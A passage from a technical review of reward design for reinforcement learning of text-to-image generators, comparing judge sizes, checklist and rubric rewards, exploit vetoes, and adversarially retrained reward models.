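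*UniWorld-V2* also describes a case where low variance was harmless. When the instruction was to turn a car red, nearly every edit in a group succeeded and scored above 0.95. The researchers discarded groups like this because the remaining differences were mostly noise. Elsewhere in their work, low variance came from exploitation, and they could only distinguish the two cases by looking at the images.

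High score variance late in training shows that the judge still scores some of the policy's images higher than others. That is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring images are good. It may only mean that high scores are harder to get from a larger judge and that the policy's scores can still rise.

### How FLUX.2-dev over-optimised a 27-billion-parameter judge

Ban and colleagues trained a policy on a large judge with an unusually large amount of human data. The judge was their own preference model, built on Qwen3.6-27B. Its data included roughly 5 million human votes on images from more than 100 generators, and the researchers had removed careless voters. They also slightly varied the colours of the training images and added noise, so that the judge would depend less on such details.

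They then trained FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone and saved five versions during training. The reward kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then fell. The best version won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator, which is no better than chance. Throughout training, the images looked at least as good as the original's, but they followed their prompts less well, and this gap kept growing. Gemini 3.5 Flash made these comparisons, so the curve shows one model's judgments of quality, not people's.

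The same experiment with PickScore, a much smaller preference model, roughly tests whether size helped. The table shows how often the best version from each run beat the original generator. The Ideogram 4 runs also included an OCR reward.

| Generator | Preference reward | Wins according to Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wins according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 27-billion judge | 50.7% | 41.7% |
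| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4 | 27-billion judge | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

The larger judge was the better reward in only one of the four comparisons. On FLUX.2-dev, the two evaluators ranked the rewards in opposite orders. On Ideogram 4, both showed more damage from the larger judge. The two rewards were also trained on different votes, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, but they give no sign that a large preference judge is safer to use as the only reward.

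These were preference rewards, which limits what they imply for judges of prompt faithfulness. A preference score covers both faithfulness and appearance, so the policy could make up for lower faithfulness with better appearance. This would not work with a judge that only checks whether the requested objects are present.

In the checklist run described earlier, the judge was an unmodified Qwen3.6-27B, and FLUX.2-dev's images lost detail. The trained generator won only 33.6% of comparisons with the original on a separate set of 791 prompts. The same underlying judge model therefore led to opposite losses depending on the question it answered. A larger model that answered only the same questions would still leave most of the picture's appearance out of the reward.

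More human data helped when Ban and colleagues used the preference model as part of a combined reward. They varied only the number of votes used to train it. The policy beat the original generator 53.7% of the time with about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. More accurate preference models produced better policies, but these policies also had to satisfy explicit checks, so the result doesn't show that more votes alone would have prevented over-optimisation.

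### What happens when only the judge changes?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, compared judges from several model families on one generator. Their team included two lead researchers from *RewardDance*. The reward measures how well the judge can predict the prompt from the image:

r = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ log p( next token | earlier tokens, image )

Tokens are words or parts of words, and T is the number of tokens in the prompt. If the prompt asks for two cats and the image shows five, the judge gives the word "two" a lower probability, and the reward falls.

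They trained BAGEL, a model that can both generate and interpret images, and tested it on GenEval and on short and long prompts from TIIF.

| Judge | GenEval | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma3, 4 billion | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma3, 12 billion | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
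| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL itself | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Among the Qwen judges, the 30-billion-parameter model did best and the 235-billion-parameter model did worst on all three tests. The differences are only one or two points, so some may be noise. In the other two families, the larger model did better on GenEval and worse on both TIIF tests. The model family mattered more than size, since every Qwen judge beat both InternVL judges on every test.

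Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ability to match an image to a description stops improving at a moderate model size, while the largest models use more of their capacity for reasoning and following instructions. They also suggest that BAGEL judges its own pictures well because the parts that draw and interpret images learned from the same data. They did not test either explanation separately. A blind spot shared by both parts could also make it harder for BAGEL to detect its own errors, though its benchmark scores show no sign of this.

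The scoring method had a much larger effect than the judge's size. With BAGEL as its own judge, asking for a rating from 1 to 5 lowered GenEval from 84.0 to 77.7. Using the probability of "yes" to VQAScore's single question gave 83.1, and predicting the prompt gave 89.5. The gap between the best and worst methods was nearly 12 points, compared with 1.5 points between the best and worst Qwen judges.

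*PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used a very similar reward and compared Qwen3-VL judges of 8 and 32 billion parameters under identical training. The larger judge gave better results on most measures. This fits the small improvement that Huang, Zhang and colleagues saw between 8 and 30 billion parameters. Whether still larger judges help remains open.

Both studies relied on automatic benchmarks or on Gemini's comparisons, so they provide little evidence about hidden damage to the pictures. A generator might also exploit this kind of reward by writing the prompt across the image, which would presumably make the prompt very easy to predict. A larger judge would read the writing more reliably, so it could be easier to exploit in this way.

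### How accurate are current judges?

Vision-language judges make many mistakes on difficult questions, even about images from generators that were not trained against them. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 prompts that are hard to satisfy but possible to check, such as a compass needle that points towards the setting sun or 23 dice that add up to 131. They collected three human answers to each of 365 questions about generated images and took the majority answer as correct.

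On 117 difficult questions that depended on precise visual evidence, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly. Agreement rose to 91.5% with a step called grounding, in which the system marks the relevant evidence on the image, for example by drawing a box around each die or extending the line of a compass needle. The judge checks whether each mark is in the right place, and the system tries again if it isn't. An ordinary program then counts the boxes or checks whether the line meets the sun.

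The 23-point improvement came with the same judge, so it cannot be due to a larger model. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.6 and kept the scoring program, each pair of judges agreed on more than 96% of the 365 questions. This agreement does not prove the judges are right, because they could share errors. But once the system had broken the task into simple visual checks, the choice of judge made little difference.

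Using grounding as a reward would take a lot of compute, because the evaluation needs about 60 calls to a vision-language model per image, or more than 1,400 for a training group of 24 images. The evaluation also gives no score when it can't mark the evidence, for example because objects overlap, so a reward would need a rule for those images. Giving them 0 would push a policy towards well-separated objects, as GenEval's detector does.

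Direct comparisons of judges of different sizes give mixed results. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on prompts that say what an image must not show, such as "a non-wooden bench". Three people labelled each of 600 images. The table shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | One question about the whole prompt | Separate questions | Separate questions with negated wording |
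|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 |

Splitting the prompt into separate questions raised every judge's score by more than 20 points. With separate questions, a Qwen judge four times as large as the smaller one scored 4.6 points higher, and an InternVL judge nearly five times as large as its smaller version scored 0.5 points higher.

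The last column shows that all four judges became less accurate when the researchers asked "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?" The larger Qwen model lost 7.8 points, half as much as the smaller one, so size did make it less sensitive to wording, but the larger InternVL model still lost 16.9. Any reward that penalises unrequested objects has to test for absence in some form, and a poorly worded question could reduce accuracy by more than a larger judge improves it.

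Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues also built a scoring system from an object detector and other small vision models. It has 1.24 billion parameters in total and reached a kappa of 72.0, higher than every judge they tested except the larger Qwen model. They set some of its thresholds using 140 of the 600 images, which gives it an advantage. Even so, a small specialised system can compete with a large general one on ordinary images.

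The most important errors for exploitation are wrongful passes. With separate questions, people agreed with 84.1% of the passes from Qwen3-VL-32B, the best judge, and 81.7% of those from the 8-billion-parameter version. About one in six images that the best judge passed was wrong. These averages do not show whether the wrongly passed images share a feature that a policy could learn to produce.

Two further studies show that training for the task can make up for size. In *EditScore* (2025), a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters predicted people's preferences between pairs of image edits more accurately than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The general model did worse than chance at judging whether an edit had left the rest of the image unchanged. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 2 and 4 billion parameters on 250,000 evaluations by Qwen3-VL-235B.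 Across 11 benchmarks, these judges agreed with people better overall than existing evaluators did. The training used no human ratings, so the small judges may have inherited the large model's mistakes.

Many kinds of judge still handle distortion poorly. Hong and colleagues found that generators trained on a range of reward models commonly produced images with artifacts.

### The missing experiment

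No published experiment seems to have changed only the faithfulness judge and then asked people to rate the quality of the resulting images. *RewardDance* comes closest. It kept the generator and algorithm the same for each set of judges and had people rate the results, but only on how well the images matched their prompts.

A direct test would train copies of one generator with small and large judges that answer the same questions. People would rate faithfulness and quality at several stages of each run. Researchers would need to compare generators that had moved equally far from the reference model, because a judge can look robust if its generator has barely changed. A robust judge's score would rise only while human ratings of faithfulness also rose. The quality ratings would show whether training with a larger judge also preserves aspects of the image that the questions don't cover.

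An early study of software agents, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023), had a similar design. It used versions of CLIP with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters to reward agents for tasks such as finding objects in a simulated house. The simulator recorded whether each agent had really succeeded. Larger reward models led to more real successes, and the researchers saw no reward hacking during training.

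Since they saw no hacking, their result can't show whether the larger models would have resisted it better. The agents also had fewer ways to cheat than an image generator, which controls every pixel. An agent in a simulated house can only show its judge views that the house contains.

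## Which changes to the reward make it harder to exploit?

A reward becomes harder to exploit when it also covers what the original check leaves out, such as distorted objects, unrequested additions and general appeal. The best evidence comes from a generator trained on a combined reward, whose images did well in blind public voting. But most of these changes only guard against faults people have already noticed. Retraining the reward on the generator's own images could also catch new faults, though this has limits too.

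### Adding a detector for distorted objects

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward because existing scorers often rated distorted images as highly as clean ones. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model. The researchers improved only the question they ask it, without changing the model.

The original question was whether the image contained anything unrealistic. An automatic procedure then collected images that the model had misjudged, used them to rewrite the question, and kept the wordings that best predicted people's labels. This took only about 200 labelled images. The final wording mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and it excludes deliberate artistic styles.

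The reward is the probability of "no", scaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1:

r = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

For the prompt about a handbag to the left of a toaster, ArtifactReward gave the clean image 0.79 and the distorted one 0.44. Across the 202 test pairs, it scored the clean image higher in 161, the distorted one higher in 39, and both the same in 2. Its accuracy was 80%, counting a tie as half, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing scorer. If any of the images used to tune the question are also in the test pairs, accuracy on new images is probably lower.

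The researchers then trained Janus-Pro again, adding ArtifactReward to each of the earlier rewards. The table shows realism on WISE, as rated by GPT-4o:

| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.36 | | 0.55 | |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
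| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every run. Hong and colleagues say that training on Grounding DINO or ORM reduces realism, but with the 1B generator, training on Grounding DINO alone raised it, and adding ArtifactReward raised it further.

The improvement also depends on the benchmark. A second benchmark uses two fine-tuned models as judges and includes a perception score that covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics. Adding ArtifactReward to Grounding DINO raised the 1B generator's perception score only from 0.42 to 0.43. The sample images show fewer distortions, but a human count of distortions would be better evidence than either benchmark.

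ArtifactReward covers distortions in general, so it doesn't need an example of each kind, such as a bent racket or an extra limb. It doesn't protect against giant lettering or an empty background, because neither is a distortion. It may even encourage plain pictures, which have less in them to distort. TextPecker, the reward for well-formed letters, similarly protects only against malformed ones.

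The question also stays fixed during training, so a policy could learn to produce the kinds of distortion that the model misses. The model's 39 wrong answers out of 202 suggest that such distortions exist.

### Do checklists and learned rules help?

Microsoft trained its image model Mage-Flow with a longer list of quality questions (Zhang, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3.5-27B separately judges eight yes/no criteria for aesthetic quality. Three apply to every picture: natural appearance, clear detail and freedom from artifacts. The other five concern people: faces and eyes, hands, body proportions, skin and pose. The reward is the share of criteria that the image meets.

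The paper states that many narrow questions are less open to reward hacking than one overall score, but it does not compare the two. Its criteria can also be exploited, because any criterion that does not apply counts as met. A landscape, for example, automatically meets all five criteria about people. A portrait whose only fault is one deformed hand scores 7/8, while the same portrait with the hands out of frame scores 1, so the policy can gain as much from hiding hands as from learning to draw them.

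The criterion for natural appearance requires the image to look like a realistic photograph, with no exception for drawings. If any of the 4,000 aesthetic prompts ask for an illustration, this criterion pushes the policy towards the wrong style.

Mage-Flow's training also includes 6,000 prompts with checklists about their contents and 10,000 prompts with an OCR reward. Each prompt has only one kind of reward, so developers do not have to weight legible text against good lighting. The aesthetic prompts may stop the network from losing its general skills. But on a text prompt, the OCR reward scores only the text and uses a version of the substring rule, so images with repeated words or oversized lettering can still get the full reward.

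Mage-Flow's GenEval score rose from 0.79 to 0.90 over 200 training steps. This is good evidence of better prompt following, because GenEval's detector was not one of the rewards. On OneIG, which also covers style and diversity, the English score fell from 0.542 to 0.536. These results do not show whether the checklists prevented exploitation, because no matching run used a single overall score.

Kao and colleagues do make such a comparison. Their method, AutoRubric-T2I, learns general rules from 256 pairs of images in which people had chosen the better one. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people might have preferred each winner and turns its explanations into reusable rules. Qwen3-VL-8B then gives the probability that each image satisfies each rule, and the reward is a weighted sum:

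r = Σ w_j · p_j(yes)

Here p_j(yes) is the probability for rule j, and w_j is the rule's weight. A logistic regression chooses the weights that best predict people's choices from the differences between the two images' scores. A penalty on the total size of the weights reduces the weights of redundant rules to zero. The researchers keep at most 20 rules, all with positive weights, so satisfying a rule can never lower the reward.

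The method then finds pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, asks Gemini what the rules have missed, adds new rules and fits the weights again. It repeats this for ten rounds. On MMRB2, a separate set of human preferences, the final rules ranked the preferred image higher 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3.

To test the rules, Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3 as the reward and with two sets of rules derived from HPSv3's preference data. One set came from AutoRule, an earlier method that gives every rule the same weight.

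| Training reward | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts | UniGenBench++ style items, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 62.7 | 64.0 | 91.7 |
| HPSv3 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 82.7 |
| AutoRule | 67.2 | 66.3 | 91.4 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 67.9 | 66.9 | 90.7 |

The last column, which measures how well the generator follows a requested style, is the clearest sign that the rules were exploited less. Training on HPSv3 lowered this score by 9 points, while training on either set of rules kept it close to the original. AutoRule did as well as AutoRubric-T2I on this measure, so the benefit seems to come from having explicit rules and not from the learned weights. The sample images are consistent with this result, since the policy trained on AutoRubric-T2I drew the hat and the snowball without adding a person.

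Kao and colleagues also note that their reward had low variance during training, and they take this as a sign of a steady signal. *RewardDance* interprets variance the opposite way, but low variance is no better evidence that a reward is safe from exploitation.

AutoRubric-T2I derives its rules from overall preferences, so they also cover visual quality and structure, unlike the checklist that made FLUX.2-dev lose detail in the experiments by Ban and colleagues. The rules might therefore detect a fault that nobody has yet identified as an exploit.

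But the rules are refined using mistakes on stored image pairs and fixed before reinforcement learning begins, so a new trick that appears during training does not lead to a new rule. Researchers could add the policy's own images and repeat the process, which takes two to four hours on four GPUs, but people would first have to label the new pairs. Scoring also takes many judge calls, 20 per image or 480 for a group of 24.

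### Combining preference, faithfulness and restraint

Ban and colleagues got better results from rewarding preference and faithfulness together than from rewarding either alone, because each reward covers some of what the other omits. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on both, using their 27-billion-parameter preference model, the best policy beat the original generator in 58.9% of comparisons judged by Gemini.

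The combination still allowed additions such as the wooden toy horse, so Ban and colleagues added a third score that checks whether the image respects the limits of the prompt. Its questions cover things the prompt forbids, the requested background and style, and prominent objects the prompt did not request.

Applying this constraint score to every prompt would be harmful, because someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may welcome unrequested flowers beside it. A language model therefore sorts the prompts in advance, and the score applies only to the roughly 31% that call for strict adherence. A prompt for a pixel-art spaceship with no background is in this group, while "cat in red moccasins" is not, because it leaves room for invention. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model's classification on 89.5% of them.

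With the constraint score, the win rate rose to 64.2%. Applying the score to every prompt gave a win rate of only 60.5%, and one picture's background became flat white. A rule against unrequested objects can thus produce the same empty scenes as a detector reward.

Before adding the scores together, the researchers subtract each score's average across the batch and divide by its standard deviation. This prevents one score from dominating the total just because its values vary more.

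### How does a veto work?

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures from the best policy trained on the three scores and found two recurring exploits. One was garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. The other was photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They then trained a second policy with a detector for each exploit.

The text detector uses Qwen3.6-27B to check whether an image contains garbled or needlessly repeated writing. The photorealism detector uses the same model to compare two pictures, one from the policy and one from the original generator, and pick the one that looks more like a photograph. It runs the comparison in both orders because the order can affect the answer. It uses a comparison because it is hard to tell from a single picture how much realism is too much. The photorealism detector runs only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic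 style.

The veto then changes the preference score as follows:

z′ = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the standardised preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit that conflicts with the prompt and 0 otherwise. A detected exploit reduces a positive preference score to zero and leaves a negative one alone. The total reward is

R = z′ + z_faith + g · z_constraint

where z_faith and z_constraint are the other two standardised scores, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest.

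Suppose a prompt asks for a storybook drawing and the generator makes four pictures. To isolate the veto, let the faithfulness and constraint scores add up to 0.2 for each picture.

| Picture | Exploit detected | Preference score | Total without veto | Total with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished photograph | Yes | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Good drawing | No | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dull photograph | Yes | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
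| Weak drawing | No | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Adding the veto moves the highest reward from the polished photograph to the good drawing. The weak drawing gets no extra reward for being a drawing and still scores lowest.

Under the veto, an image that passes the detectors keeps the preference score it already had. If passing added a bonus instead, the policy could raise its reward by removing all writing or by making drawings flatter than the original generator's, even if the images were worse.

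The experiments strongly support this choice. The table shows how often the best policy from each run beat the original FLUX.2-dev according to Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Use of the detectors | With the 27-billion preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for passing | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto, applied to every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Veto, only where the exploit conflicts with the prompt | 63.5% | 57.1% |

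The veto did far better than the bonus with both preference rewards. It also did better in GPT-5.4's evaluation, by 9 and 17 points. Restricting the veto to relevant prompts also helped a lot with the larger preference model, but hardly at all with PickScore. Without that restriction, the photorealism veto could penalize a photograph the user had asked for.

The first and last rows are less encouraging. Adding the best version of the veto did not raise the overall win rate. Clean text accounted for 9% of the vetoed policy's wins, compared with 3% for the policy without vetoes, which suggests that the text detector worked. But the vetoed policy also lost clearly to the original generator on 234 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 204 without vetoes.

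Only 92 of those losses were on the same prompts, so Ban and colleagues averaged the weights of the two networks. The averaged generator won 66.0% of comparisons judged by the larger preference model and 62.6% of those judged by PickScore. Averaging two versions from the same vetoed run gave 64.4% and 56.1%. The vetoes therefore seem to have helped mainly by producing a network with different strengths from the other one.

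### What did people prefer?

The strongest evidence for the combined reward comes from Arena, a public site where people choose between images from two models without knowing which model made each one. The original FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133 and the averaged generator scored 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, that 69-point gain means winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original.

Most of this gain came from training on the three scores alone, which raised the policy to 1,190, 57 points above the original. Vetoes and averaging together added the last 12 points, which is within the margin of error of about 13 points for the averaged generator. Ideogram 4 also improved, from 1,204 to 1,224, with the three scores plus an OCR reward and no vetoes. The researchers had seen no clear exploits in its images.

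These votes show that people liked the images more overall, but they don't measure how often garbled text or unwanted photorealism still appeared. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be partly due to chance.

The vetoes stop only exploits that someone has already found. They also depend on the detectors' accuracy. If the polished photograph in the example looked just enough like a drawing to pass, it would regain the full 1.5. Training may therefore favour exploits that the detectors miss, and developers would need to audit the images again after each run. The constraint score is broader because its question about unrequested objects covers anything that stands out, such as a toy horse or a person.

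### Retraining the reward on the policy's images

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, tried to avoid listing exploits in advance. Their method, Adv-GRPO, updates the reward model as the policy changes. It treats a set of good reference images as positive examples and the policy's latest images as negative ones. The reward model learns to minimise

−E[ log R(reference image) ] − E[ log(1 − R(policy's image)) ]

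where R is its score between 0 and 1. This raises the scores of the references and lowers those of the policy's images. The policy then has to become more like the references to regain its reward.

Suppose the policy starts adding an attractive person to every picture, while the reference images contain people only when the prompt asks for them. Retraining the reward model can then teach it to give pictures with the extra person a low score, even if nobody has noticed the exploit. Like a KL penalty, retraining doesn't require a list of exploits, but unlike the penalty, it leaves the policy free to move towards better pictures.

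The references were eight images per prompt from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than the Stable Diffusion 3 model being trained. When the reward was PickScore, the researchers retrained it only while the model's average score was above the references' average. They treated a higher score as a warning of exploitation because the references were supposed to be better. An exploit that raised the model's average score without pushing it above the references' average would not trigger retraining.

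In another version, the reward came from a small classifier on top of DINOv2. The researchers kept DINOv2 fixed and repeatedly retrained the classifier, which scored both the whole image and randomly chosen patches so it could respond to local texture as well as overall layout.

They did not retrain the OCR reward. It compares strings by a fixed rule, which leaves nothing for this kind of training to adjust. They used a fixed mixture instead:

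r = λ · OCR reward + (1 − λ) · CLIP similarity to a reference image

The combined reward weights the OCR reward by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and the similarity by 1 − λ. Suppose λ is 0.7. If larger lettering raises the OCR reward from 0.9 to 1.0, the policy gains 0.07. But if the lettering also hides the scene and lowers the similarity from 0.80 to 0.55, the policy loses 0.075, so the combined reward falls.

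Twelve trained raters compared pairs of images on 100 prompts for each reward. The table gives the main results Mao and colleagues report:

| Reward in their method | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained | Flow-GRPO on fixed PickScore | 70.0% on image quality |
| PickScore, retrained | Original generator | 72.6% on aesthetics |
| OCR and CLIP similarity, fixed | Flow-GRPO on OCR alone | 85.3% on aesthetics |
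| OCR and CLIP similarity, fixed | Original generator | 77.6% on match to the prompt |
| DINOv2 classifier, retrained | Flow-GRPO on fixed DINO similarity | 75.2% on aesthetics |
| DINOv2 classifier, retrained | Original generator | 72.4% on aesthetics |

In the OCR experiment, both policies had the same measured text accuracy, 0.91, but the mixture produced much more attractive pictures. This is evidence for adding reference images to the reward, not for retraining it. The mixture's pictures were still slightly less attractive than the original generator's, so it reduced the damage but did not remove it.

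The main Flow-GRPO runs also appear to have had no KL penalty. A separate run with a penalty reached an OCR reward of only 0.80. Liu and colleagues reached 0.92 with a penalty on a related generator, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better in the comparison. The win rates therefore do not show that reference images protect quality better than a well-chosen KL penalty.

The PickScore and DINO comparisons are closer to a test of retraining. In both, people preferred the policy whose reward kept changing, although that reward also learned from reference images. Retraining PickScore did not completely remove its bias, and the researchers still saw some loss of image quality compared with the original generator.

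The DINOv2 reward gave broader gains. People preferred images from the generator trained with it to the original generator's on aesthetics, quality and match to the prompt. In separate runs on text and object prompts, the reward raised OCR accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, though it included neither measure. Some of this improvement probably comes from imitating Qwen-Image. But imitation doesn't explain all of it, because people also preferred the DINOv2-trained generator to one trained directly on the reference images, with win rates above 70% for aesthetics and quality.

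Retraining the reward model can catch a new exploit only if the exploit makes the policy's images differ from the references in a way the reward model can detect. If Qwen-Image's reference images often have plain backgrounds or malformed hands, retraining won't teach the reward model to penalize them. The DINOv2 classifier also never receives the prompt, so it could give a high score to an attractive picture with the wrong number of giraffes.

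Researchers could directly test whether a reward protects against unseen exploits by leaving a known exploit, such as the extra person, out of every rule and detector. They would then train one policy on a fixed reward and another on a retrained reward, using the same references for both, and have people count how often the exploit appeared.
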